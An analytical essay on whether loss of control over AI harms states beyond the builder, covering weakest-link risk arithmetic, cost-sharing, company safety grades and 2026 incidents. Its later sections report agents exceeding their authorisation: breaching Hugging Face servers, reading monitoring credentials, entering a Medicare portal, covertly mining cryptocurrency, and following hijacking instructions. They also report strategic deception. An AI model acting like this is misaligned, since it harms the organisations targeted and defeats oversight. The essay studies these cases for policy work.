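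Other countries may also dislike their protector. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system with a decisive advantage over every other would give the few people in charge of it unprecedented power at home as well as abroad. Some versions of the plan also go beyond defence. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. His model was US nuclear policy, which offered other countries help with peaceful uses in return for non-proliferation and was ultimately backed by military power. His plan relies on a strong leader to make careless developers more careful, so it accepts that their standards matter.

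### One discovery, many adopters

The best-shot rule fits the discovery of new safety methods better than it fits defence, since one breakthrough could serve everyone. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that money and talent should go to the key technical problems. They also point out that some states may form what economists call a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they would provide it even if nobody else contributed. A leading state with much to lose from its own systems might well fund alignment research alone.

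Blomquist and colleagues attach the condition that the solutions must be able to reach the whole world, and protection may still have to wait for the least careful developer to adopt them. A simple formula shows how discovery and adoption fit together. Let K be the quality of the best method anyone has found, and let a be the share of its benefit that a given developer obtains by using it, from 0 to 1. If the least careful developer sets everyone's risk, then

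protection = K × (smallest a).

Suppose the best method has a quality of 9, and three developers get 100%, 80% and 20% of its benefit. Protection is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. Doubling the method's quality would double protection to 3.6, and so would raising the last developer's share of the benefit from 20% to 40%. The better investment is whichever costs less. Protection would be zero if the last developer ignored the method, however good it was, or if nobody had found a method that worked.

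For many present-day harms, the bottleneck seems to be getting developers to use existing methods. The Singapore participants concluded that these methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better ones would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. For sexual imagery made without consent, for example, they describe the science as comparatively mature and say protection is held back by a lack of common standards, the slow spread of known measures, and safeguards that users can remove.

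That conclusion does not apply directly to loss of control. The participants were writing about AI incidents in general, including misuse, and their research priorities for loss of control include many unsolved problems. They want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and reliable ways to tell whether a model is concealing its aims. Developers cannot adopt these methods until they exist, so research at the front of the field may be the more urgent need for the most capable systems. Known measures, such as close monitoring and limits on what an agent can access, are worth spreading now.

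A leading developer can encourage others to adopt careful practices as well as discover them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and others copy it to compete. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks the practices at the top are still badly inadequate. He also objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence too, and points out that a company could set the same example from second place. Recruiting can spread practices this way only if companies compete for the same staff, so it is likely to work better between two American companies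 than between an American company and a Chinese one.

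## The view that the harm falls mostly on the state that built the system

Other countries have a stake in how carefully a developer works only if its failures would reach them. But a system that escaped control might do most of its damage in its developer's own country, where it would have the most access and people would depend on it most. If so, a careless developer in China is mainly a danger to China, and Americans have little more reason to pay for its safety than for the safety of Chinese coal mines.

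A brief search found no published work that defends this view at length. Its best arguments concern access, reliance and disconnection, so these have no named advocate here. Several writers make claims that fit part of the view, though most of them also expect some of the harm to cross borders.

### Why the builder might suffer most

An uncontrolled system starts inside its developer's own data centres. It may already have passwords, permission to change the developer's code, and connections to customers, who probably include banks, hospitals and ministries in the same country. It would have to break into most foreign targets first. Its copies would also need somewhere to run, and few countries have many of the right chips. This need for chips is more reassuring for China than for America. Parrack's estimate that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI implies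 that a Chinese system would find far more chips in the United States than at home.

The state that built the system would probably also rely on it more than its rivals would. Its companies and armed forces have reason to adopt domestic AI first, and rival governments have security reasons to keep foreign AI out of their networks. If a system locked administrators out of critical infrastructure, as in the scenario from Stix and colleagues, a country that had never connected its hospitals and ports to that system would be less exposed. But the difference in exposure shrinks as developers sell more services abroad or publish models that anyone can download.

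Other countries could also disconnect by ordering internet providers to block traffic from the affected country. A week of lost trade might cost much less than a crippled power grid. On Hirshleifer's island, this would be the inner wall. The block has to be in place before copies of the system have crossed, which requires early warning, and it would not stop a pathogen that travellers carry over the border.

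These arguments can only apply to bounded loss of control, since the strict kind kills everyone, wherever the system was built. Much of the burden of containment could well fall on the state that built the system, which would have to shut down and rebuild the systems it depended on. This makes local harm plausible in some cases but doesn't show how common those cases are.

### When a rival's accident looks like good news

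A stronger version of this view is that one state's accident may even help its rivals. A serious failure could destroy data centres, turn the public against AI, and occupy the state's best engineers for a year. Its customers might move to a foreign supplier.

The closest published argument comes from a second RAND paper, which divides national competition in AI into five races. Four are about developing the technology, using it for military power, adopting it across the economy, and dominating the global market. The fifth is about managing large-scale risks, and RAND suggests that handling damaging incidents well could give a country an advantage in all five. Concluding that a government should welcome an accident abroad goes a step further. A government that reached this conclusion could act on it without sabotage, by keeping quiet about a flaw it had noticed in a rival's system.

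This reasoning requires great confidence that the damage would stay where it started. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, argues that winning the race will matter little if it creates "hazards that no country can contain". Even a contained accident could hurt competing states if customers everywhere lost confidence in AI or the affected government mistook the failure for an attack. The hard-nosed version is most plausible for a medium-sized accident, costly enough to set a rival back but too small to frighten the rest of the world, and no state can choose the size of a rival's accident.

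### Being careful for one's own sake

If the harm is local, safety is a national public good, and foreign governments can leave the builder's government to provide it. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis and colleagues (2024) note that international cooperation is costly and complex, and that some AI issues do not need it. They list cross-border harm as one of four reasons for states to cooperate. The others are companies moving to places with looser rules, differences in how well governments can regulate, and the need for national rules to be compatible. So states might still want to agree on some rules even if all the harm were local.

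Sheehan's advice is close to what someone who thinks the harm is local would give. His July 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each keep developing AI while reducing the risks for the sake of its own national security, whatever the other does. The two governments had agreed after a summit in Beijing to set up a dialogue on AI, but he thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries.

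But Sheehan thinks the harm could also reach other countries. One of his two reasons for holding talks is that safer systems in both countries would reduce the risk of "AI catastrophes that could spill across borders". The other is that governments with no information about each other will assume the worst. He does not expect American officials to trust a Chinese claim to be taking a risk seriously, but he thinks they could often tell through dialogue whether their counterparts had thought hard about it.

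These two parts of the article are compatible, because a country can have ample reason of its own to be careful even though its failure would also hurt others. Sheehan leaves open whether national self-interest produces enough care, and he concedes that his approach may prove insufficient. China's record is only partly reassuring. He describes its AI rules as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models, which shows that a state will regulate without a treaty. But the early rules were meant to protect the government's control of information online, so they are evidence that China acts on risks its leaders care about. Loss of control over AI may or may not become one of those risks.

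In support of their "local first" approach, Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional problems. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards. They expect many of AI's immediate problems, such as unreliable infrastructure, to appear locally too, and think that solving them would often reduce global risks.

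This passage is advice about where to begin, and it allows that advanced AI may eventually pose "rapid, borderless risks", so it does not support the claim that the harm will stay local. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because a country can learn from an accident only if it survives. Some lessons from a coding agent that deletes a database will carry over to more capable systems, but a system that can hide its intentions may need safeguards that no earlier failure would have suggested.

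### What the builder would pay for

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the state that built the system 500 and the whole world, including that state, 2,000. The measure is worth 5 to the builder (1% of 500), so the builder declines to pay 10 for it. The measure is worth 20 to the world (1% of 2,000), so the builder's decision leaves the world worse off.

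Now suppose that 700 of the world's loss would fall on a rival state. The measure is worth 7 to the rival, which would not pay the full cost of 10 either. But the two states together value it at 12, which is the simplest case for a safety transfer. If the rival paid 6 and the builder 4, each would come out 1 ahead, and all other countries would benefit for free.

The builder will pay the full cost if its own loss would exceed 1,000, because 1% of that loss is more than 10. Its decision doesn't depend on how much everyone else would lose.

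| Builder's loss in an accident | World's loss, builder included | Value of the measure to the builder | Value to the world | Does the builder pay 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 5 | 5 | No, and the measure is not worth its cost to anyone |
| 500 | 2,000 | 5 | 20 | No, although the world would gain |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 20 | 80 | Yes, although most of the benefit goes to others |

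In the last case, the harm is global and falls mostly on foreigners, but the builder still pays for the measure alone. So the builder does not necessarily spend too little when an accident would hurt everyone. For a single measure like this one, it spends too little only when its own loss is below 1,000 and the world's loss is above 1,000.

A builder also has to decide how much care to take, and here the argument is less reassuring. A builder that would lose 2,000 will pay up to 20 for each percentage point of risk it removes, while a world that would lose 8,000 should be willing to pay up to 80. If the first few points cost less than 20 each and later ones cost 30 or 40, the builder will stop after the first few, even though the later ones are worth their cost to the world. How much this matters depends on how quickly safety becomes expensive, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

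A rival that wants to help also cannot see how much the builder expects to lose. A builder that would have paid anyway could claim to expect a loss of only 500 and let the rival cover half the bill.

### How much a selfish country would spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate what prevention is worth to the United States if it counts only American lives. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and reduce the total because the benefit comes later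 than the cost. The estimated benefit is at least $646 billion.

Fewer than one in 25 of the lives saved would be American, but the package would still be worth its cost to the United States alone because the country has a large population and puts a high value on each life. On the same assumptions, a country of 10 million people would gain only about $20 billion, too little to justify buying the package by itself. China, with about 1.4 billion people, would break even if it valued each life at around $1 million.

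The estimate has weaknesses as a guide to AI. The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, although Shulman and Thornley regard it as a low bar and think 0.5 points more likely. A return of about $1.60 on each dollar might not persuade a finance ministry that has seen public projects cost more and deliver less than planned. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the spending, so the package as a whole could be worth its cost even if the AI part were not.

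As in the shared-cost example, a measure that achieved the same reduction for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone on these cautious figures, but a coalition of countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. He starts from the usual American valuation of about $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000, more than the country's annual output per person. His main case assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. On those assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of national output every year, even if future generations are given no weight.

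Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in 65% of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. The best amount was zero in 33%, mostly ones where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. If the risk in his main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, spending nothing would be best.

Extinction would harm everyone, so these results support the point that self-interest can justify a great deal of spending on a shared danger. They do not show how much a particular government would spend, because Jones models society as a single person who both faces the risk and controls the spending that reduces it. A government that regulates only some of the world's dangerous developers would get less safety for its money, and it might hope that other governments would pay.

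Both papers also conclude that spending is too low even by a selfish standard. Shulman and Thornley write that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes, and Jones thinks underinvestment in reducing AI risk is very likely. If they are right, indifference to foreigners cannot fully explain the shortfall, because a government that cared only about its own citizens would already be spending more.

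### Why a builder might still do too little

The state that built the system may bear only a small share of the loss. This is most likely when a small country hosts a capable developer, or when the system would do most of its damage abroad. It is less likely for the United States or China, which have large populations and economies to lose.

A government or developer may also underestimate the danger. In Jones's main case, believing that the risk is a tenth of its true size cuts a large budget to zero. Informed people disagree widely about the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and whose mean estimate was higher. Shulman and Thornley point to a "winner's curse" that makes such errors worse. If the true chance of disaster from deploying a system is 3%, and three developers estimate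 it at 1%, 3% and 5%, their average is right, but the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that thinks it is 1%. Telling that developer how much foreigners would lose may do less good than convincing it that its own country is in danger.

The remaining possibility is that the people who decide would bear less of the loss than their country would. A company cannot lose more than it owns. If an accident would cost the builder state 2,000 and the company 300, the measure in the example is worth 20 to the state but 3 to the company, which will not pay 10 for it unless someone forces it to.

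There is reasonable evidence that AI companies are in this position. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they keep large private gains without bearing the full social costs, and it includes loss of control among the catastrophic risks. For example, when a company releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the victims and the institutions that have to respond bear most of the costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace. Companies that invest heavily in safety may also fall behind faster competitors.

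*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds and found the same mismatch. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with them. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from lost privacy to dangerous capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about loss of control. An executive would be more exposed to human extinction than to a privacy breach, but would still be only one of the billions of people at risk.

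Political leaders can have similar incentives. Sheehan expects national decisions to follow political as well as national self-interest, and the two can differ. A leader may take credit for a fast-growing AI industry this year and leave office before an accident happens. A state that is behind may also gamble on unsafe technology to gain an advantage over a bitter rival, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in a model of technology races.

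When companies are the problem, their own government has the most direct remedies. It can make them liable for damage, require tests before deployment, or tax the chips they use and spend the money on safety research, an option Jones raises. It can do all of this without a foreign partner, and a rival state that paid for a company's safety measures would be covering a cost that domestic law could have imposed on the company. The case for outside help is stronger when the government already holds its companies responsible for the harm they could do at home, and the remaining safety measures are worth their cost only if losses abroad are counted too.

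## How the risks of several developers add up

A government that has decided to pay for safety work abroad has to choose which developer to help. The choice is easy under the strict weakest-link rule, because only money spent on the least careful developer achieves anything.

### What the strict rule implies

Under a strict weakest-link rule, safety work reduces the overall risk only when the least careful developer does it. Most people who call that developer the weakest link probably don't accept this, because they also think that safety work does some good wherever anyone does it.

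Suppose one developer has a 20% chance of losing control of a dangerous system and another has a 5% chance. Eliminating the second developer's risk would make people safer, because its system might have escaped when the first developer's did not, and one escape is enough to cause the harm. Under the strict weakest-link rule, there would be no benefit, because only the largest risk matters.

The strict weakest-link rule suits Hirshleifer's island because the sea reaches the same height all round the coast, so if it gets over the second-lowest dike, it has already come in over the lowest. AI developers do not obviously face a single test like this. Each builds its own systems, and they may lose control of them for different reasons. The least careful developer is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone, but a careful developer could also cause one.

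### Adding up independent risks

Suppose three developers have a 1%, a 5% and a 20% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the next decade. Suppose too that the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the decade unharmed only if all three avoid failure, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 24.8%,

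where each p is one developer's risk. The strict rule would give 20%, the largest of the three. Simple addition would give 26%, which is slightly too high because it counts a future twice if two developers fail in it.

The table shows what happens if one developer halves its risk.

| Change | Chance of at least one failure | Fall in that chance | Chance under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | – | 20% |
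| Halve the 20% risk | 15.4% | 9.4 points | 10% |
| Halve the 5% risk | 22.8% | 2.0 points | 20% |
| Halve the 1% risk | 24.4% | 0.4 points | 20% |

When risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, so safety work counts roughly in proportion to the risk it removes. In this example, each percentage point that a developer takes off its own risk lowers the total by between 0.76 and 0.94 points, with the largest reduction coming from the riskiest developer. The example is therefore a mild case of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link rule.

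The least careful developer can still be by far the best one to help. Halving the largest risk does about 25 times as much good as halving the smallest, and it may also be cheaper, because a careless developer has probably not yet taken the easiest precautions. But cost can now change which developer to help first, which it could not under the strict rule. Halving the 20% risk does nearly five times as much good as halving the 5% risk. The 20% developer may be abroad and hard to influence, while the 5% developer is at home. A government should then start at home if halving the foreign risk would cost more than about five times as much as halving the domestic one.

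If failures are independent, each additional developer raises the total risk, even if the newcomer is as careful as the rest. Ten developers with an independent risk of 2% each have an 18.3% chance of at least one failure between them. Under the strict weakest-link rule, the figure would be 2% however many developers there were. Similarly, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems that depend on several people's effort and finds that, under this rule, adding identical people leaves reliability unchanged. If people differ, it finds that larger groups are less reliable, because they are more likely to include someone for whom effort is very costly.

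If an eleventh developer with a 10% risk joins those ten, the total rises to 26.5%. The newcomer is five times as risky as any of the others, but the ten careful developers together still pose almost twice its risk. By the same arithmetic, one developer that runs an independent 2% risk every year has an 18.3% chance of failing at least once in ten years.

### When failures share a cause

The strict rule's answer of 20% is correct if the safer developers fail only when the riskiest one does. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the riskiest developer fails in 20, the middle one in five and the safest in one. At least one developer therefore fails in 20 futures if the safer two fail only alongside the riskiest, and in 26 if no two developers fail in the same future. If the failures are independent, the total is between 20 and 26.

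With these three developers, the overlap between their failures hardly changes the total risk, but it greatly changes how much each developer's safety work reduces it. If the overlap is complete, halving the middle developer's risk doesn't lower the total, because it only prevents failures in futures where the riskiest developer fails anyway. With ten developers at 2% each, the total ranges from 2% if they all fail together to 20% if no two ever do.

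The risks from different developers are likely to overlap somewhat, because developers train their systems in similar ways and some train their models on the outputs of others' models. A flaw in a shared alignment method could show up at several companies at once. Alignment might also turn out to be much harder than expected for everyone.

Even a strong shared cause can leave the total far from the strict rule. Suppose that in half of futures alignment is easy and nobody fails, while in the other half it is hard and every developer's risk doubles, to 2%, 10% and 40%. Each developer's average risk stays the same. The chance of at least one failure is 23.5%, and halving the middle developer's risk still lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 when the failures were independent. The strict rule holds only if the riskiest developer is certain to fail whenever anyone else does. Nobody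 has measured how closely AI developers' failures are linked, but a link that strong would be surprising.

Developers' risks can also be linked because one company's carelessness could make its competitors less careful. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety. One of its reviewers noted that the leading developers' safety frameworks allow a company to apply its own rules less strictly if competitors do not have similar ones.

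Suppose the careless developer's presence has doubled the other two developers' risks, from 1% and 5% to 2% and 10%. The total risk is then 29.4%. If outside help halves the careless developer's 20% risk and nothing else changes, the total falls to 20.6%. If the other two also return to their old standards, it falls to 15.4%. In this example, more than a third of the full reduction comes from developers who received no help. This supports concentrating on the least careful developer better than the strict rule does, but only if the others regard that developer as a serious competitor.

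### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has treated each developer's carelessness as fixed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if everyone is careful and wants the best for the world. It occurs when several people can each take an action that would affect all of them, and each uses their own judgement to decide whether it would do more good than harm. The paper shows that somebody will take the action more often than is best for the group.

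Release decisions fit the weakest-link pattern. If a kind of AI system is too dangerous to release, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 10% with one developer, 41% with five, and 65% with ten. The developer that releases it is the one that most underestimates the danger, as in the winner's curse that Shulman and Thornley describe.

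The least careful developer may therefore be a different company each time. A government could spend years raising standards at a known laggard, only for a company with a good record to make the fatal misjudgement. Helping the laggard would remove some risk but would not prevent other companies' mistakes. A rule that no developer may release such a system until outside testers have agreed would address mistakes at every company. Sharing test results could also help if it corrected developers who were too optimistic about safety, but if every developer relied on the same flawed test, they might all release the system.

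Bostrom and colleagues favour a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone would give weight to the group's judgement instead of relying only on their own. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, disputes this and points out that they concede that history does not support the principle. The objection has some force, because people who acted against the prevailing view have often been right, and a group with a veto can block good ideas as well as bad ones. But history is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody could recover from, because no such mistake can appear in the record. The case for waiting for others to agree is strongest for systems that could cause such a mistake, and much weaker for a release that the developer could reverse.

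### Weighting by capability and containment

A developer's carelessness contributes little to the total if the developer is unlikely to build anything dangerous, which is the main point of those who think the leading developer matters most. The arithmetic can include this. For each developer,

risk contributed = b × e × u,

where b is the chance that it builds a system capable of catastrophic harm, e is the chance that the system escapes control if it does, and u is the chance that nobody else contains the escape in time.

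Suppose nobody can contain an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A careless follower with a 10% chance of building a system capable of escaping, and a 20% chance of losing control of it once built, contributes a 2% risk. A more careful leader with a 90% chance of building one and a 5% chance of losing control contributes a 4.5% risk. The leader contributes more than twice as much risk, even though it is only a quarter as likely to lose control of a system it builds.

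Containment may widen the gap, because a weaker system would probably be easier to stop. If others could contain 80% of escapes from the follower but only 20% from the leader, the follower would contribute 0.4% and the leader 3.6%.

| | Chance of building a dangerous system (b) | Chance of escape (e) | Contribution if nobody can contain it | Chance that others contain it | Contribution after containment |
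|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless follower | 10% | 20% | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Careful leader | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 20% | 3.6% |

These inputs are invented, but the formula shows which ones matter. Without containment, the follower becomes the bigger danger once its chance of building a dangerous system exceeds 22.5%. With the containment figures in the table, that threshold rises to 90%. So people who agree about how careful each developer is could still disagree about whom to help if they disagree about how well others could contain an escape.

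The length of time also matters, because followers catch up. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is probably better because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained for those.

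An eight-month gap could keep b, the follower's chance of building a dangerous system, low for the next year but not for the next decade. If both developers in the example eventually have a nine-in-ten chance of building such a system, and nobody can contain an escape, the follower contributes a risk of 18% and the leader 4.5%. The leader-first view fits the near term better, and the weakest-link view fits a longer period in which many developers reach dangerous capabilities.

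Failures that overlap are also harder to contain. If ten developers each have a 2% chance of losing control and fail only together, the chance of any failure is 2%, compared with 18.3% if they fail independently. But when they do fail, all ten lose control at once, and no developer has a trustworthy system to contain the others' systems. Spreading one safety method to every developer could therefore make escapes rarer but the remaining ones worse. This is a reason to share several methods, or methods that fail in different ways, but only a weak reason to withhold a good one.

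### Who the least careful developer is

Applying these formulas to real developers would require knowing each one's chance of losing control of a dangerous system. No comparable estimates seem to have been published, so people rely on indirect evidence.

Americans who think the least careful developers are Chinese often cite the US government's tests of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The 94% and 8% figures on bypassing safeguards in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* come from this evaluation.

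CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider feeds an AI agent malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Hijacking is closer to loss of control than answering a criminal's question is, because a hijacked agent acts against its own user. But the agent is still obeying another person, so this is mainly evidence about misuse. The results are also some evidence about control, because a developer that neglects protection against misuse might well neglect control too. They are old by AI standards, though, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but included no safety tests.

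CAISI also has an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. In the announcement, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be right, but they would be more convincing if an institution outside both countries had repeated them.

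Evidence about deception, which matters more for loss of control, differs less between countries. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in July 2025 and found warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception. The essay says these findings match what leading American developers have reported.

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies more broadly. A panel of seven experts graded them from 0 to 4.3 in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The area most relevant to loss of control is "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced systems, its monitoring of models used internally, and its safety research.

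| Company | Country of parent company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
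| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

American companies score higher on average, at 1.78 compared with 0.74 for Chinese companies. But the gap between the best and worst American companies is about twice the gap between those averages, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. The three failing companies come from three different parts of the world. On this evidence, a government that wanted to help the least careful developer should not choose by nationality, and the American government could find a company to help in its own country.

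The grades are weak evidence of how likely each company is to lose control of a dangerous system. A score of 0.47 can't be converted into a probability, and Mistral's last place matters less if Mistral is unlikely to build such a system soon. The top companies also did badly in the area most relevant to loss of control. Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "risking an irreversible loss of control". A leading company with a D+ may be more dangerous than a company with an F that is well behind in the field.

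The index also rewards openness, which is not the same as safety. It relies mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, and the other four have the lowest scores. This is probably partly because careless companies have more to hide and partly because companies that say little get worse grades than they deserve. The index leaves out many smaller developers, any of which could be less careful than all nine.

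Actual failures provide evidence besides the grades. The best-known escapes of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from systems built by leading American companies, but there is also at least one Chinese case. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which was authorised for its task. *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced ROME, describes a training system that was supposed to run agents in secure, sealed-off environments. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the incident properly.

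Counting incidents would probably make the leading American companies look worse than they are. They have the most capable agents, so they have more opportunities for a serious escape, and they are under more pressure to disclose one. The Future of Life Institute notes that California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Chinese rules that the institute lists require companies to report unlawful content and misuse by users, but do not directly address catastrophic failures.

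Disclosure varies within countries as well. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and the institute found no commitment to do so from xAI or Mistral. If one company had 10 escapes and disclosed five, while another had 40 and disclosed two, the company with more escapes would look safer to the public.

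## How far harm from an uncontrolled system spreads

The risk to a country from a foreign developer losing control of an AI system depends on both how likely that is and how much of the damage could reach the country's people. The system might stay on its developer's computers and act on foreign targets over the internet, or copies of it might end up running in other countries. Acting from a distance is easier because it takes only a connection, but copies are the bigger worry because the harm would continue even if the developer turned off all its own machines.

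### Channels and barriers

Harm from an escaped system could reach another country through at least five channels.

- Programmers in most countries download code from the same few public registries, so tampering with one registry can affect users almost anywhere. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, and according to Inc. Russia the lawsuit mentions an incident at RubyGems, a registry of this kind.
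- Companies rent computing power abroad, and foreign customers run models far from the people who built them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, was testing AI agents when some of them began to target real people and organisations. American companies had built the models, but a British institute was running them.
- When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users copy its flaws along with it. An accident can then begin inside the country that suffers from it, and nothing has to cross a border on the day.
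- Markets pass losses from one country to the next. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes, thinks that failures like those of 2026 "could easily occur in financial markets". The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put finance among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, along with information and national security.
- A government could mistake an agent's break-in for a deliberate attack, as Tsinghua CISS warned, and a small intrusion could then become a military crisis.

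Each barrier against these channels stops only some of them. Isolation is the strongest, because an agent cannot send commands to a computer that has no connection to it. The Pentagon keeps secret and top-secret material on two networks with no outside link, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. The article covers a disputed case on a third network, which connects to the internet. WIRED reported that a contractor for the consultancy Accenture linked a personal AI agent to this network for about two months, and Accenture replied that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. There is no evidence that anything reached the isolated networks. But Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency hacker, warned that harmful code could behave normally on the connected network and act differently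 once somebody transferred it to an isolated one. Most hospitals, ports and banks need outside connections to operate, so few could rely on isolation.

A government can also filter traffic at its border, as China does. Filters are good at blocking addresses already listed as dangerous, but worse at spotting strange behaviour at ordinary ones. Few would flag the kinds of pages that OpenAI's agents reportedly used. According to Fortune (2026), the agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and researchers traced more than 100 of the agents' messages to simple text-sharing sites.

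Copies of a large model can run only on particular hardware, but this does not limit what the original can do over a network.

The last barrier is to deploy a system only at home, so that no foreign hospital or bank depends on it. This helps if the danger is that the system fails its users, but not much if the system seeks out targets by itself. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that had no customers in any country and that OpenAI never intended to release.

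Stix and colleagues would put the barriers around the AI system itself. They advise developers to give a system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and to check beforehand whether a failure could spread from one connected system to another. These precautions would work against every channel at once, but only the people who run the system, not foreign governments, can take them.

### The incidents of 2026

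Until 2026 people could only argue about whether such harm would cross borders, but there are now dozens of real cases, most of them from tests in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for. On October 1 OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (Nairametrics, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents*, 2026). California's attorney general alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during internal tests and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces such risks. Nobody outside the company can yet say how typical the published cases are.

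The attack on Hugging Face is still the most serious that OpenAI has found. Between July 11 and July 13, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. California says that Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks repairing the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems. Some of these were credentials for the company's own security monitoring.

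The best-documented case outside the United States occurred in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept access to the portal. In all, the company's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

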